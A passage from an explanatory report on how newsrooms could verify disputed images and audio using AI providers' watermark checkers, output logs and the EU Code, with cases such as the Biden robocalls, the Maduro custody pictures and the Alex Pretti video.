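The public learned who was behind the calls through a news report, not directly from the account. In February, Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150 to make the recording. Kramer admitted arranging the calls. State investigators had separately traced the calls through phone companies' records.

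The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges, including voter suppression. Nobody at that trial needed ElevenLabs' records to prove that the voice was synthetic, because Kramer didn't claim that it was Biden's.

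## How newsrooms could use provider records

ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the Biden robocalls within five days. That was quick for a company investigation, but editors had only hours to decide whether to broadcast the recording and how to describe it.

A newsroom can't subpoena a provider, so it depends on what the company is willing to tell it. But an editor has more options than a judge, who must either admit or exclude an exhibit. The editor can hold a picture back, publish it with an explanation of the doubts, or update the story the next day. Short retention periods are also less of a problem for newsrooms than for courts. Even the 72 hours that Gemini keeps a temporary chat can be enough if the newsroom asks on the day the picture appears.

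### Where a lookup fits in a verification desk's work

Malachy Browne, who directs visual investigations at The New York Times, gives journalists a set of questions to ask about any video, quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. They include where, when, by whom and why somebody filmed it. A verification desk might work through a disputed picture like this:

1. Source: who posted the file first, were they there, and can they send the original?
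2. Earlier copies: was the picture online before the event it supposedly shows?
3. Location: do the buildings, signs and roads match maps and other pictures of the place?
4. Time: do the shadows, weather and clothing fit the claimed date and hour?
5. File marks: does the file carry signed metadata or a watermark?

Checking for marks takes seconds, so a desk can do it as soon as the file arrives. A request to a provider takes longer and should go out after the search for earlier copies. By then the desk will have the cleanest version of the file, which gives a fingerprint search its best chance. It will also know the earliest date the picture appeared, which it can compare with the date of any record. While the provider searches, the journalists can keep checking the location and time, which they will need if the search finds nothing.

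Newsrooms can settle some disputes without a provider's records. In March 2026, several Taiwanese news outlets published a picture of Nicolás Maduro, the ousted Venezuelan leader, in a solitary cell in Brooklyn. Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’ image as real* (2026) explains that the image had circulated since early January and that others had quickly exposed it as fake. A search for earlier copies would have caught the mistake. A provider that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted the record more than a month before the outlets could have asked about it.

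### What journalists can use now

OpenAI's public checker works best on original exported files and on audio clips of 10 to 60 seconds. OpenAI cautions that a detected signal shows only that one of its tools processed the file, not how much the tool changed. It treats an empty result as inconclusive because the file may predate the marks the checker looks for, or someone may have damaged them. The company's developer documentation adds that another company's model may have made the file.

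The checker doesn't accept video, so journalists have tried uploading screenshots of clips, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of European public broadcasters. Fact-checkers already use it routinely for still images. On December 2, 2026, Lead Stories traced a viral picture to OpenAI's tools in *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026).

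Google tested its SynthID Detector with journalists before opening it to everyone. The detector accepts images, video and audio, among other files, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Users can also check a video of up to 90 seconds in the Gemini app, which, according to Google, specifies which segments carry the watermark, such as the sound between 10 and 20 seconds. This is useful for footage that mixes real pictures with a synthetic voice. However, Gemini combines the watermark result with its own reasoning, which has produced the kind of errors described earlier. A news desk should confirm the result in SynthID Detector before publishing it.

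Other companies released checkers in the summer of 2026:

| Checker | Files | What it looks for | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs | SynthID, signed metadata | No video |
| Google | Images, video, audio | SynthID from Google and partners | Missed a photograph of a screen |
| Meta | Images, video, audio | Meta's own watermark | Missed some cropped images |
| TikTok | Images, video | Watermarks and metadata from ByteDance apps | Preview version |
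| Nvidia | Video | Statistical traces of AI generation | Mixed results in a trial by EBU Spotlight |

None of these tools searches past outputs. OpenAI lets newsrooms apply for higher limits on its checker, but its help page describes no way to request a search of its records. A reporter who wants a search has to ask the press office, which can refuse. The robocall case suggests that a company may be more willing to search its records when outside analysis already points to its software.

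A useful request to a provider would include the best copy of the file, its hash and the date it first appeared. The reporter should ask whether a record matches the file, when the system made the matching output and whether the customer uploaded a picture. The reporter could also ask how long the provider keeps records and whether customers can switch logging off.

### What the EU Code promises the media

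The European Commission's Code promises media organizations and fact-checkers free and unlimited access, even from small providers. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users, but not journalists. Signatories may withhold their detectors for watermarked text from the public because the results are less reliable, but they must still give access to verified experts, including journalists.

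OpenAI has signed the Code, but its published terms are narrower. Newsrooms have to apply for higher limits and may be refused, and OpenAI offers its text detector only to research, academic and similar institutions. These terms may change, because the Code's duties took full effect for older systems only on December 2, 2026. Newsrooms outside the EU have a weaker claim to access, because the Code concerns tools that companies make available in the EU.

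The Code is unclear on whether this access extends to logs. Read literally, its rules on marking techniques would include them, but its glossary defines a detection mechanism as one that detects watermarks or verifies signed metadata. A provider could cite that definition to refuse newsrooms access to its log.

By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that this is meant to save people from running every company's detector in turn. Signatories can build a common system that routes each query to the right detector, put a public "signpost" in each file that identifies the detector to use, run a shared detector, or use a comparable method.

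A signpost would also help with log searches, because it would show a newsroom which provider to ask. Files whose marks have been stripped would have no signpost, so the newsroom would need a query that reaches every provider. The Code doesn't require companies to extend the common system to log searches, though the routing method could probably handle them.

### The pictures of Maduro in custody

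On January 3, 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Maduro. Within hours, several pictures supposedly showing him in custody had appeared, and news organizations treated them differently.

One picture showed agents in military fatigues leading Maduro away from a plane. CBS News' *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture* reports that the network's verification team checked the picture with Google's SynthID tool and concluded that it was probably made or edited with Google AI. The team also found a video generated from the picture. The video appeared online around 6:30 a.m., 12 hours before CBS reported that a person in shackles had left Maduro's plane, so the posting time alone showed that it couldn't be footage of that arrival.

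Full Fact found the watermark in only some copies of the picture, perhaps because people had cropped, filtered or photographed the others. Its fact-checkers concluded from the strong visual similarities that all the copies were the same image. They also compared it with genuine footage of the night arrival, in which the people around Maduro wore black jackets.

If Google had searched a log, it might have matched the unmarked copies too. The log could also have dated the picture and, if Google recorded uploads, shown whether somebody had started from a real photograph. But Full Fact had already answered the main question from the cleaner copies, so the log would mostly have saved it some work.

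A log would have been more useful for a second picture, which showed Maduro in an aircraft with American soldiers. Two AI detectors gave CBS inconsistent results, and the network couldn't confirm the image. In *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced* (2026), Lead Stories reports finding no credible news organization, government site or verified official among the image's initial sources. The New York Times decided not to publish it. *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026), a CounterPunch essay about that decision, reports that Times analysts were suspicious of the two rows of windows, which didn't match any aircraft they could identify.

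A match in any provider's log would have been much stronger evidence than the detectors' conflicting results. Nobody knew which generator to suspect, so the Times would have had to ask every company. Even if none had found a match, the windows would have been a good reason to hold the picture back.

Trump posted the third picture, which showed Maduro handcuffed and blindfolded aboard a US warship. It was cropped and of poor quality, and may have been a photograph of a printout or a screen. Poynter (2026) reports that the Times found AI detectors of little help. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* quotes a column by Meaghan Looram, the paper's director of photography, who wrote that "currently there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images". The Times published the picture with caveats, reasoning that the president's endorsement made it newsworthy even if it was fake. It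 now appears to be authentic.

A log search could not have helped the editors much. Cropping and rephotographing make a search more likely to miss a record, so an empty result would have been even weaker evidence than usual. A match might have misled them if somebody at the White House had sharpened a genuine photograph with an AI tool. The Times could make its choice without settling whether the image was synthetic, which a court can rarely do.

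### The video of Alex Pretti

On January 24, 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. AI images of him soon circulated. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, found that someone had used Gemini to manipulate one of the images, which showed an officer without a head.

Four days after the shooting, the news outlet The News Movement released a genuine video it had filmed on January 13. In it, Pretti shouts at immigration agents and kicks out a taillight on their vehicle, and agents tackle him. NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality* (2026) reports that many viewers insisted the video was AI-generated.

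According to a transcript published by Grabien, the outlet said it got the footage after receiving a tip that agents were blocking the corner of East 36th and Park Avenue. Its team arrived around 10:15 a.m. The BBC then compared the man's face with Pretti's and reported a 97% match. Mediaite's *BBC Confirms Authenticity of Viral Video Appearing to Show Alex Pretti* notes that on air, the BBC's Ros Atkins also pointed to the man's coat.

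The 97% face-match score received a lot of attention, but it is almost no evidence that the footage came from a camera, which is what viewers were asking about. A face match helps to show who is in a video, and a good deepfake of Pretti would also match Pretti's face.

Other evidence was much better. Max Shapiro, a Minneapolis attorney, had filmed the same encounter on a phone, starting just after the taillight broke. TribLive reports that both videos show the vehicle's rear door swinging open. A forger would have had to fake both recordings consistently, and Shapiro would have had to lie. Pretti's family also had good reason to want the video to be fake, but a family representative told ABC News (2026) that it showed Pretti, who had described the incident to them.

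The viewers who called the video AI generally had no particular generator in mind, so finding no match in the providers' logs would have reduced the doubt only slightly. A search might even have found a match. Poynter notes that after other shootings, people used AI to "unmask" an agent and to clean up security footage. If somebody had done the same with frames from the Pretti video, a provider that keeps logs would have had a record matching genuine footage.

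The dates would have exposed the mistake, since the provider's record would have been newer than the published video. The News Movement could also have shown its camera files from January 13. A provider that told a reporter only "yes, we have a match" would have given doubters false evidence that the video was synthetic.

### Whether to believe the company

A reporter cannot check whether a provider has hidden a record that would embarrass it, which is a reason to doubt an empty result much more than a match. If the provider sends its stored copy with a match, the reporter can compare the two pictures, whereas an empty result leaves nothing to examine.

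A provider's interests also affect how credible its answer is. A provider that admits its system made a damaging fake is more believable than one that denies it, for the same reason the Pretti family's confirmation was persuasive. A signed result would at least stop a provider from changing its answer later.

Newsrooms could also jointly run the kind of blind test suggested for courts, mixing pictures they had generated with the provider's system into their real requests. Such a test would not reveal whether the provider had hidden one particular record, so a newsroom should still attribute the answer to the provider instead of presenting it as its own finding.

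### Protecting sources and unpublished stories

A newspaper that sends a leaked video to an AI provider reveals that it has the video, and the provider may be the subject of the story. The file may also show where the source was standing. If the search finds a match, the provider might suspend the account that generated the video, which would alert the forger to the inquiry.

Signatories to the Code must delete submitted files after each check and may not use them for unrelated purposes. They may keep minimal data such as traffic logs for a limited period, but these could show which newsroom sent a file and when. OpenAI promises not to store files sent to its checker unless the law requires it. These promises cover public checking tools, so a reporter who emails a file to a press office would need a separate agreement.

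The Code also encourages companies to ask for data that is derived from a file but doesn't reveal what the file means. For a log search, the newsroom could compute the fingerprint on its own computer and send only that. The provider would recognize a picture only if its own system had made or edited it, so a genuine leaked photograph would normally match nothing, and the provider would learn very little about it.

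This method would require the provider to give newsrooms its fingerprinting software, which would also help people evade the search. A reviewer also couldn't compare the pictures unless the newsroom later agreed to show its copy. A newsroom could send the fingerprint first and consider sharing the file only if the provider reported a possible match. An organization that served many newsrooms could also forward the requests, so that the provider didn't know which newsroom was asking.

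Sources also need protection from other people's lookups. If a reporter disguises a source's voice with a generator, as in the earlier example, anyone could submit the published recording and get a match. A newsroom service should therefore never return the account name or the prompt, which police and litigants can seek through the courts.

### What to tell readers

Readers may take "the company found no record" to mean that a picture is real. *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people confused information about a file's origin with the truth of its content. In the paper's own interviews with 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, participants frequently overlooked platforms' AI labels and paid more attention to titles and comments. Readers would probably miss a caveat in a footnote or a menu, so newsrooms should state in the same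 sentence as the result that the picture could still be synthetic.

Tiered access would reduce the problem. The public could use the tools that look for watermarks and signed metadata, while verified newsrooms could also receive log results, with the date, a small copy of the matching picture and a note of any upload. The Code encourages tiers because detailed results may confuse the public. A journalist might pass on a "no match" without explaining the limits of the search, so the provider should include those limits in every answer.

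Trusting News, which advises journalists on earning trust, recommends that newsrooms explain how they verified a picture instead of just calling it verified. For a provider's record, the wording could follow the result:

| Result | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Match, made before the event, no upload | "The company's records show that its system generated this image two days before the march. We compared its copy with the one online." |
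| Match, with an upload | "Somebody edited this picture with the company's tool. We have not established what they changed." |
| Match, made after the picture first appeared | "The company has a later copy. It does not show that the original is AI-generated." |
| No match | "The company found no record, but the image could still be AI-generated." |
| No answer | "The company did not say whether it had searched its records." |

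An editor who already has strong evidence that a picture is real should usually leave a search of provider records that found no match out of the headline, or out of the story. In the Pretti case, the second camera and the family's confirmation were enough, and mentioning the missing records would have made readers wonder which generators had not been checked.
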